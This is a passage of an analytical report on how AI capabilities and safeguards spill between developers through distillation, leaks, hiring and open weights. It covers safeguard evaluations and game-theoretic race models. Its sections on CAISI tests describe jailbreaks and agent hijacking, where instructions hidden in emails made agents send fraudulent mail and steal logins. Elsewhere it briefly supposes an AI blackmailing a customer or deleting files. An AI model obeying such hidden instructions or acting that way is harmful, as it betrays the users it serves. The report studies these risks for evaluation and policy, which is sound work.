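Papers also reveal methods. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's chatbots, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model the following year. Companies have since become more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, which by some estimates is about as long as followers take to catch up.

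An open-weight release gives followers the finished model to run, study and train further. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. By some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumber the contributions of the major American providers combined, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Downloads are a crude measure of use, and DeepSeek started from a low base, but knowledge clearly flows from China to America too.

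### People, suppliers and leaks

New employees bring knowledge that nobody wrote down. Former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, who had been its vice-president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021. Safety knowledge can move the same way. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, joined Anthropic in 2024. It is hard to measure what each person taught the new employer, especially because confidentiality agreements discourage people from discussing it.

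A supplier that works for several developers can spread knowledge between them, as Irregular did when it told its customers about the fault in its tests. It can also expose data from all of them at once. In *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*, Shazhaev (2026) writes that an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software, exposed training data from several major AI companies in March 2026. He doesn't name the companies or say how much data got out, so it is unclear what a rival could have gained.

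Anthropic also had a leak that week, when it accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a routine software update. Developers copied about 512,000 lines within hours. The model did not leak, but the code showed how Anthropic organises the work around the model, such as how the agent remembers things and uses tools.

Shazhaev argues that competitors can now copy years of engineering decisions. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a competitor doing so, and he is promoting his own approach to protecting AI infrastructure. Code containing those decisions could also help a rival copy some safeguards, because it would normally include the rules for when an agent must ask for permission.

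### How does distillation work?

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls the model whose outputs a developer distils the teacher and the model it trains on them the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The process has four main steps:

1. The developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, often with a model's help.
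2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including the reasoning if possible.
3. It throws out bad answers, such as code that doesn't run.
4. It trains the student to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student to reduce

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

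where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student gives to that token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to *L*. If training raises the chance to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. Over many answers, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes. Training then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. This helps with questions that have no simple right answer.

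In January 2025, DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, using about 800,000 examples, according to its R1 paper. This gives a rough idea of how much data is enough to pass on a skill, although a larger student model might need a different amount.

### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies got around this by using resellers.

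| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and using tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, using tools and computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. An exchange is not quite the same as a training example, but DeepSeek's count is less than a fifth of the number of training examples it used to distil R1, while MiniMax's is about 16 times that number. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude alone probably can't explain much of its progress, but it may also have learned from other models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that eleven days earlier, OpenAI had told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride"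 on its models and those of other leading companies.

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. If this is right, a follower can begin learning from a leader's new model within a day of its release, long before it could hire anyone who had worked on that model.

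Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and similar evidence. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. It published summaries but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its counts or tell how many of the exchanges went into training. The resellers make this harder, since one network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

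None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, point out that OpenAI and Google also published evidence of similar campaigns in the same month. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it used its findings to argue for them.

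Even if the numbers are accurate, people disagree about how much of this was wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a years-old debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using fake accounts breaks Anthropic's rules, but training on another model's answers is common.

### What could outsiders find out about Kimi K3?

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

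Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who said that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable. But Moonshot could have trained K3 on answers from earlier Claude models, or added some of Fable's answers near the end of training.

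China's commerce ministry made the same point about timing. It also said that the American claims lack any actual evidence and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry didn't name any of those companies, so its accusation is no easier to check than the American ones.

The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, statistically analysed answers from Moonshot's K3 model and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on text written by Claude. But a great deal of such text is on the public internet, so the result can't show whether Moonshot collected it covertly. It also can't show how much the text helped.

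In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fake accounts and, in one case, secretly passing nearly 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Moonshot allegedly presented Claude's answers as Kimi's and later trained Kimi on them. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

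Separate accusations from two companies make it more likely that Moonshot distilled American models. But outsiders still can't tell how good Kimi would have been without distillation, which matters more for how quickly followers catch up.

### What a copied model leaves out

Anthropic also says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It reports no test of this, but there are good reasons to expect it.

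Developers protect their models by training them to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous questions and answers, checking who their customers are and watching for suspicious accounts. Their staff also decide when to stop a test and whom to call.

A company distilling Claude sees only its answers. If the company sends a million programming questions, Claude will refuse very few, so the company's model will learn a lot about programming and little about refusing. The company may also discard those few refusals as failed answers. The answers don't include the developer's customer checks, monitoring or staff procedures.

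A follower can copy restrictions if it wants them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censor-approved alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to make its models more restrictive in ways it chose.

Other routes can carry more of the safeguards, depending on what the leader publishes and what the follower is willing to pay for.

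| Route | Safeguards that could come with it |
|---|---|
| Seeing a product | Visible refusals and rules, but not how they work |
| Published papers | Safety methods and tests, if the developer publishes them |
| Open-weight models | Trained refusals, which users can remove |
| Distillation | Refusals that appear in the collected answers |
| Hiring | Almost any, if the new employer will pay for them |
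| Shared suppliers | Tests and warnings |
| Leaks | Whatever the leaked files contain |

A leader's safeguards might also limit what a follower can copy. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76% with their filters off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would learn from few examples of this skill.

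This would be good news for safety, but it is only one possible explanation. Moonshot might be further behind in this field or care less about it. Filters like Anthropic's would also not stop a follower from developing the skill independently. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that GLM‑5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Z.ai was not among the three companies Anthropic had accused in February.

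### Tests of DeepSeek's safeguards

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT‑5, GPT‑5‑mini and gpt‑oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). Its 19 benchmarks covered security as well as ability.

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. NIST reports that with a common jailbreak, the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

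CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those running on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole users' login details.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, not through DeepSeek's online service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes. The results therefore leave out any filters that DeepSeek adds to that service. They are a fair guide to what people get when they download the model, but may make DeepSeek's own product look less safe than it is. The American group also included an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt‑oss, but a group average does not show how that model did.

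The evaluation also had a political purpose. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) notes that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". An agency with such a purpose might choose tests that favour American companies or play down results that don't. But the gap between 94% and 8% is very large, and anyone can download R1 and try a public jailbreak on it.

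Critics have mostly objected to CAISI's tests of ability. After CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, a popular forum thread called the evaluation "a hit piece", according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The complaint was that developers of open-weight models can't prepare for private tests. That complaint isn't very convincing, because American developers couldn't prepare for CAISI's private programming test either. It also has little bearing on whether DeepSeek had become safer, because CAISI published no safeguard results for V4 Pro in that evaluation.

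### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The next detailed results on safeguards were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested how the model handled 30 openly malicious hacking requests. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective one. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

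But GLM‑5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved developing attacks but had no openly malicious purpose. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all ten. On sensitive biology questions, GLM‑5.2 answered more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models.

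GLM‑5.2's best results were against hijacking. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, then hid it in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM‑5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM‑5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

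We would expect this pattern if Z.ai had learned from other companies' failures. Public attacks have often worked on some developer's model, and other developers can train their models to resist them. That training protects less well against new attacks. But this explanation is a guess, as Z.ai published no safeguard or hijacking results of its own. GLM‑5.2 may simply be better at telling a user's instructions from a stranger's.

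CAISI tested the American models with the filters their customers encounter, but tested GLM‑5.2 with only the safeguards trained into it. The comparison of refusals therefore shows the difference between using an American company's service and running GLM‑5.2 oneself. That is more relevant to misuse than whether Z.ai is worse at training a model to refuse, which the comparison doesn't show. Anyone with the weights can also remove the trained refusals, so they are only a partial barrier.

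The results for Kimi K3 were less reassuring. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks or carry out offensive operations. It also completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluation covered only hacking, so K3's safeguards may be stronger on other subjects.

The CAISI results are only weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that distilled models lose safeguards. GLM‑5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI evaluated, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation. But the companies differ in many other ways, including how much they spend on safety. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with a rival's outputs and one without, and compare what they refuse.

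### Would developers gain by sharing safety research?

A leader could help more of its safeguards reach followers along with its capabilities by publishing its safety research. People disagree about whether this is in the leader's interest, and much of the argument comes from online forums rather than published studies.

One forum argument is that developers should share safety methods, even while they keep capabilities secret, because one developer's safety failure hurts them all. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can win the customer by showing that Claude can, which is easy to do. But if ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic will find it hard to prove that Claude never would, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether.

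The same argument implies that developers will spend too little on safety. Suppose five developers could each save $20 million if all of them used a new safety method that costs $30 million to develop. The method is worth $100 million to the industry, but no developer would pay for it alone. A developer that already had the method would gain by giving it away if its rivals' accidents also harmed it. But it might keep the method secret if doing so would win it $50 million in sales.

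Critics on the same forums reply that customers can see some differences in safety quite easily, and will choose a model that answers harmless requests over one that refuses them. On this view, a company with a better method of teaching models what to refuse has a commercial advantage to protect. Others object that such refusals are no longer a large part of safety research.

Whether safety works as a selling point probably depends on the risk. A business will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is slightly less likely to cause a global catastrophe, since a catastrophe would harm the business whichever supplier caused it. Developers might therefore guard their work on everyday reliability more closely than their work on hazards that affect everyone.

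But research on shared hazards can also reveal how to make AI systems more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on human preferences, partly as safety research. The method was later important in making chatbots useful enough to sell. Methods for supervising very capable models could have a similar effect, because better supervision also improves training.

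The evidence on what developers actually do is thin and comes from anonymous, second-hand accounts. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become more cautious about publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. One forum writer reported private conversations in which former OpenAI employees differed on how freely they could publish. Anthropic researchers said they had considerable freedom, but that writing up results takes time away from other work. The forum writer thought that lack of time, rather than secrecy, probably explained most unpublished safety work.

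The self-driving car industry offers some support for the pessimists. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why companies in that industry keep crash data to themselves, and found that some treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But car buyers can judge safety more easily than buyers of AI models, so the advantage may be larger for car companies.

Universities and governments have less reason to hold back. Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo, a set of tests for agent hijacking, for anyone to use, and CAISI used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A follower that wants to check its own agents can start with tests like these without waiting for a rival to publish.

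Developers share information when it protects their own business. The Insider reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data about attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum. They could share safety methods the same way, but they may have less reason to, because better safeguards might help one company win sales from another, whereas copying harms all three.

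## When does it pay to wait and let a rival go first?

Followers get much of a leader's knowledge cheaply, even if they didn't mean to follow. A developer could also follow on purpose, by holding back a product until a rival has launched a similar one and shown what goes wrong.

Waiting benefits a developer when the failures it expects to avoid would harm it more than being late would. This can easily be true when a failure hurts only the company that made the product. It is less likely when the harm spreads to rivals, and waiting could be disastrous if an early lead in AI keeps growing. These conclusions come from theoretical models, none of which uses measurements of what AI developers gain or lose by waiting.

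### Why being second can be better

In 1988 Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the research on first-mover advantages and sorted them into three kinds. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology through patents or practice, take scarce resources before anyone else wants them, and win customers who later find it hard to switch. A leading AI developer might hire the best researchers, reserve the most chips and get businesses to build their software around its model.

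Lieberman and Montgomery also listed the advantages of entering late. Latecomers can copy the pioneer's research and enter after the pioneer has shown whether the product works and sells. They can also exploit changes in technology or taste that the pioneer is slow to notice.

If latecomers gain enough, nobody may want to go first. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale modelled this in 1994, using firms that each have private information about whether an investment is good. A firm that waits can see how many others invest, but its profits come later. Waiting is the better choice if all the others are sure to invest at once, but a firm learns nothing by waiting if none of them do, so each firm ends up investing with some probability. Sometimes few happen to invest at first, the rest take this as bad news, and investment stops even though it would have been profitable.

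Heidrun Hoppe (2000) studied two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that may turn out to be worthless. The first to adopt it finds out whether it is, and the other learns this without taking the risk itself. The firms compete to be first when the technology will probably succeed, but each may prefer to be second when success is doubtful.

These economists were mainly interested in whether an investment makes money. A failed investment mostly hurts the firm that made it, but that is not always true of an AI safety failure.

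### An illustration with two developers

Suppose two developers can each launch a similar product. This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The product is worth *V* to its maker, but a developer that waits loses a share *d* of that value, for example because some customers have already signed up with its rival. Both products have the same flaw, which causes a loss of *C* with probability *p*. After seeing the first product, the second developer avoids the flaw with probability *r*.

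If failures hurt only their maker, the first developer can expect *V* − *pC*. The second can expect (1 − *d*)*V* − *p*(1 − *r*)*C*, because the flaw can now strike only if the developer failed to learn. Going second is therefore better when

*prC* > *dV*

The left side is the expected harm that the second developer avoids, and the right side is what it loses by being late. If *V* is 100, *d* is 0.1, *p* is 0.3, *r* is 0.8 and *C* is 60, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 × 60, or 14.4, and the right side is 0.1 × 100, or 10. The first developer can expect 82 and the second 86.4, so waiting is the better choice.

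A small drop in *r* would reverse this result. Waiting is no longer the better choice if *r* falls below about 56%. The earlier illustration of six conditions for learning from a rival gave only 53% in its more favourable case, which would be too low.

The calculation also assumes that the flaw affects both products or neither, or that the first launch reveals it even if nothing goes wrong. If instead the flaw affects each product independently, and the second developer learns only from an actual failure, then seven times in ten the first product does fine and the second developer learns nothing. Waiting then avoids only 4.3 of expected harm and still gives up 10.

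### When everybody waits

In the original example, both developers would like to be second. Suppose each has to decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to launch now or wait one round. If both wait, they launch together in the next round. Each has then lost 10 and learned nothing, which leaves it with 72. Launching now is worth 82 whatever the other does, while waiting is worth 86.4 if the other launches and 72 if it doesn't. If the other launches with probability *q*, the two choices are equally good when

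86.4*q* + 72(1 − *q*) = 82

This makes *q* about 69%. If each developer launches with this probability, both wait about 9% of the time. This deadlock becomes much more likely as the loss from waiting shrinks. If a developer loses 2 instead of 10 from a round's delay, *q* falls to about 14%, and both wait about 74% of the time.

Having more developers makes this worse. Each is indifferent between launching and waiting only when there is a 69% chance that at least one other will go first. With five developers and the original numbers, each therefore launches with a probability of about 26%, and all five wait about 23% of the time.

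The deadlock disappears if everyone knows that one particular developer will go first, since the others can wait for it. Frontier developers don't appear to be deadlocked. They release new models every few weeks, which suggests they think they would lose a lot by waiting or expect to learn little from each other's failures.

### When a failure also hurts the rival

A failure could also hurt the other developer, if customers lose trust in AI generally or a government responds with rules for the whole industry. Suppose that with each failure, the developer responsible still loses *C*, and its rival loses a share *s* of that amount, or *sC*.

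The first developer now expects to pay *pC* for its own failure and *sp*(1 − *r*)*C* for its rival's. The second expects to pay *p*(1 − *r*)*C* for its own and *spC* for its rival's. The difference between these totals is (1 − *s*)*prC*, so going second is better when

(1 − *s*)*prC* > *dV*

| Share that spreads (*s*) | Left side | Right side | Value of going first | Value of going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
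| 0 | 14.4 | 10 | 82 | 86.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 10 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 78.4 | 68.4 |

With these numbers, waiting is no longer worthwhile once about 31% of the harm spreads. At *s* = 1, the second developer's informational advantage disappears. It still learns from the first, but the first benefits just as much from its rival's safer product, and both suffer equally from the first failure.

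A developer still has reason to take account of a rival that is about to launch anyway. It must then choose between launching at the same time and waiting. The rival's failure would hurt it equally either way, so *s* drops out of the comparison. Waiting again avoids 14.4 of expected harm and loses 10, even if all the harm spreads. Shared harm gives a developer less reason to want its rival to go first, but the developer can still gain by learning from a rival that does.

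The model also assumes that both developers survive the first failure. *C* includes only the developers' own costs, so a choice that is best for both of them could still be bad for everyone else.

### Could the leader's advantage become permanent?

In the illustration, the loss from waiting is fixed at 10%, and with no shared harm, waiting would be worthwhile for a loss of up to 14.4%. The loss could be far higher if an early lead in AI helps a developer extend that lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a February report from the research organisation RAND, models when this might happen.

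His model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work that people can. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. When hardware is plentiful and any temporary head start has ended, two gaps determine whether this happens. One, *x*, is how much better the leader's technology is, and the other, *z*, is how much more widely it uses AI. With slightly simplified symbols, they change at the rates

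*x*′ = *ax* + *βz*

*z*′ = *ρx* + *bz*

Here *a* and *b* describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means that the follower tends to catch up, and −0.14 would halve a gap in about five years. The other two numbers describe how the gaps affect each other. *β* is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and *ρ* is how much the use of AI increases when the technology improves.

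If *a* and *b* are both negative, the lead fades only when *ab* is greater than *βρ*. Suppose *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *βρ* is 0.01 and the lead fades. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, *βρ* is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the follower is good at copying.

A lead can also grow because *a* is positive, meaning that better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, or because the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later hold back the follower if the leader can afford to expand faster.

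Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of between three months and two years. In about 21% of them, the lead was the kind that fades. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about 51% of the simulations.

These percentages depend heavily on the range of values simulated, so they are not forecasts. The simulations drew *a* evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so AI progress fed on itself in more than six runs out of ten. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold leads. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, or about one in 18, produced a lead that large. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own improvement in a way that rivals can't match should therefore find a decisive advantage much less likely.

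A longer head start barely affected how often the lead faded, because in this model that depends on the feedbacks. But it made extreme leads more common. When investment responded quickly to success, the share of extreme leads rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

A follower that waits to find out which kind of lead it faces may also lose the chance to respond. Sytsma tested strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. They prevented a 100-fold lead in 93% of the cases where AI progress did not feed on itself, but in only 12% of the cases where it did.

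The report is about blocs of countries, so its findings may not apply to competition between companies. The leading AI company has recently changed about every seven weeks, so being ahead doesn't seem to help a company extend its lead, though this could change. The model also leaves out misuse, loss of control and alignment failures. Its leader never has an accident, so its follower can't benefit from observing one. The report is therefore useful for thinking about how much a developer might lose by waiting, but it can't show whether the benefits of waiting would justify that loss.

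### Waiting until the technology is safer

A developer can also wait for its own research to make a product safer, whatever its rival does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race of this kind between two states developing a risky technology such as an AI weapon.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up. It can wait, deploy the most powerful AI it knows how to build, or, at higher levels, deploy a weaker and safer one. The most powerful AI is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, the risk disappears. Each state's payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and −*e* for losing, where *e* is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the states.

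In one example, a state at level 1 that deploys its best version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it waits until level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1% chance, but its rival may win in the meantime.

Stafford and colleagues found that the lagging state usually waits until it has caught up if enmity is moderate or if its weaker technology has little chance of winning. If enmity is high and its technology is good enough to win, it deploys early despite the risk of disaster. That risk is then greater than if the two states were equally advanced.

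When enmity (*e*) is very low, both states can wait until the technology is completely safe. Let *w* be the chance that one attempt with the weaker version ends the race, by victory or disaster. In the example, neither state needs to deploy early if *e* × *w* is at most 0.02, twice the reduced risk. If *w* is 12%, this condition holds only when losing is at most about a sixth as bad as a disaster. Having both states wait is the safest outcome the model allows, but they might not manage to coordinate on it.

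Safety research can also shorten the wait. In another example, with *e* at 0.3 and one state ahead, both hold back if deploying their best versions carries a risk of more than about 20%. If research reduces the risk to just under 17%, both deploy those versions immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises. A lesson from a rival's failure might have the same effect, by making a dangerous product just safe enough to launch.

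But the states in this model learn only from their own research. Neither can learn from the other's disaster, because a disaster ends the game. The result shows when a follower might wait for better knowledge, but not when it might wait for a rival to make the first mistake.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites this model and studies a similar problem for two companies. Each company can develop its AI at a speed of up to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a speed *g*. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, it risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's.

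The companies' behavior depends on *λ*, a measure of how dangerous it is to race. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, holding back can be stable, but it can't be stable for both companies to race regardless. Between these values, either outcome is possible. When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

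When holding back is stable, the leader may pause to let the follower catch up, provided safety is not too far behind. The follower develops as fast as it can until it draws level. In the two-developer illustration, the leader would have no reason to pause, because the only reason to wait was to learn from the other's product. Here both companies benefit as safety knowledge advances, and neither has to fail first. In the middle range, though, a leader can't get both companies to hold back just by slowing down, because its rival may keep racing after it catches up.

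## Does a close race make developers less careful?

A leader that slows down for safety gives its rivals time to catch up, and the smaller its lead, the less time it can spare. In most theoretical models of AI races, a close race therefore makes developers less careful. The effect is weaker if safety work slows developers only a little or if the losers also benefit, and it could disappear if developers immediately shared everything they discovered. The main direct evidence about how people behave comes from an online game with a £2 prize, and this evidence is weaker than the study's title suggests.

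### A leader's safety depends on its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

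A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, and can then expect a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

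*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*

or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

If enmity is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.75, and a lead of 0.8 or more gives complete safety. If a leader that is 0.2 ahead chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the second team, compared with 0.1 from letting the leader win. If the leader chooses 0.25, winning and losing are each worth 0.05 to the second team, so it lets the leader win.

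The threat that the second team will cut corners is enough to make the leader cut them, even if the second team never deploys anything.

### When knowledge narrows the lead

In this model, capability spillover makes the leader less careful. If a follower copies enough of the leader's methods to cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 75%. The leading AI companies overtake one another about every seven weeks, so their leads are probably small. But nobody has measured capability or enmity on the model's scale, so we can't use the model to predict how careful a company with a seven-week lead would be.

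Knowledge about safety can have the opposite effect. In the original model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduces speed by *k* units instead, the score is *c* − *ks*, and the same reasoning gives *s* = Δ/(*ke*). Suppose all the developers learn from one developer's failure how to isolate their models with less loss of speed, which halves *k*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can then raise its safety level from 0.25 to 0.5.

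Rivals often gain both kinds of knowledge at once. If the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2 while the cost of safety halves, the leader's safety still falls from 0.75 to 0.5. For the leader to become safer, the cost of safety has to fall by a larger proportion than the lead. An incident report is more likely to meet this condition than distillation, which passes on abilities more reliably than safeguards.

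A failure could also convince developers that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. Losing to a rival would then seem less bad by comparison, so *e* would fall. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a lead of 0.2 would again allow a safety level of 0.5.

### Is it dangerous to know how capable a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

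| What each team knows | *µ* = 1 | *µ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 12% |
| Every team's capability | 59% | 24% |

The teams are safest when none of them can tell whether it is ahead, because each then picks a level of safety that suits an average race. When capabilities are public, two nearly level teams can see that a tiny cut in safety would decide the race, so each has a reason to undercut the other until almost no safety is left. A team with a big lead can be more careful, but this doesn't make up for the extra danger in close races.

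Learning about a hazard is different from learning about a rival's capability. Teams in this model already know exactly how risky each level of safety is, so they have nothing to learn from a failure. The result may be a reason not to publish training progress or test scores, but it isn't a reason to hide the cause of an accident. In practice, a single report can reveal both a developer's capabilities and the cause of an accident, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in did.

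Fudenberg and Koh write that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in a paper on international technology races, examine how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that hiding capabilities can be dangerous. Armstrong's teams choose their safety once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's two companies can keep adjusting their speed. If both are keeping pace with safety knowledge, each can respond when it sees the other speed up, which discourages both from speeding up. But if a company can keep a new model secret for some time before releasing it, it can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds.

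Companies' agreement to hold back can survive far more secrecy when racing is more dangerous, which the model measures with *λ*. In the earlier example, such an agreement was impossible when *λ* was below 0.5 and could survive any delay when *λ* was above 1. Between those values, there is a maximum delay. With a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety, the maximum is about 0.09 units of the model's time when *λ* is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75, and 0.87 when it is 0.95. These units don't correspond to months.

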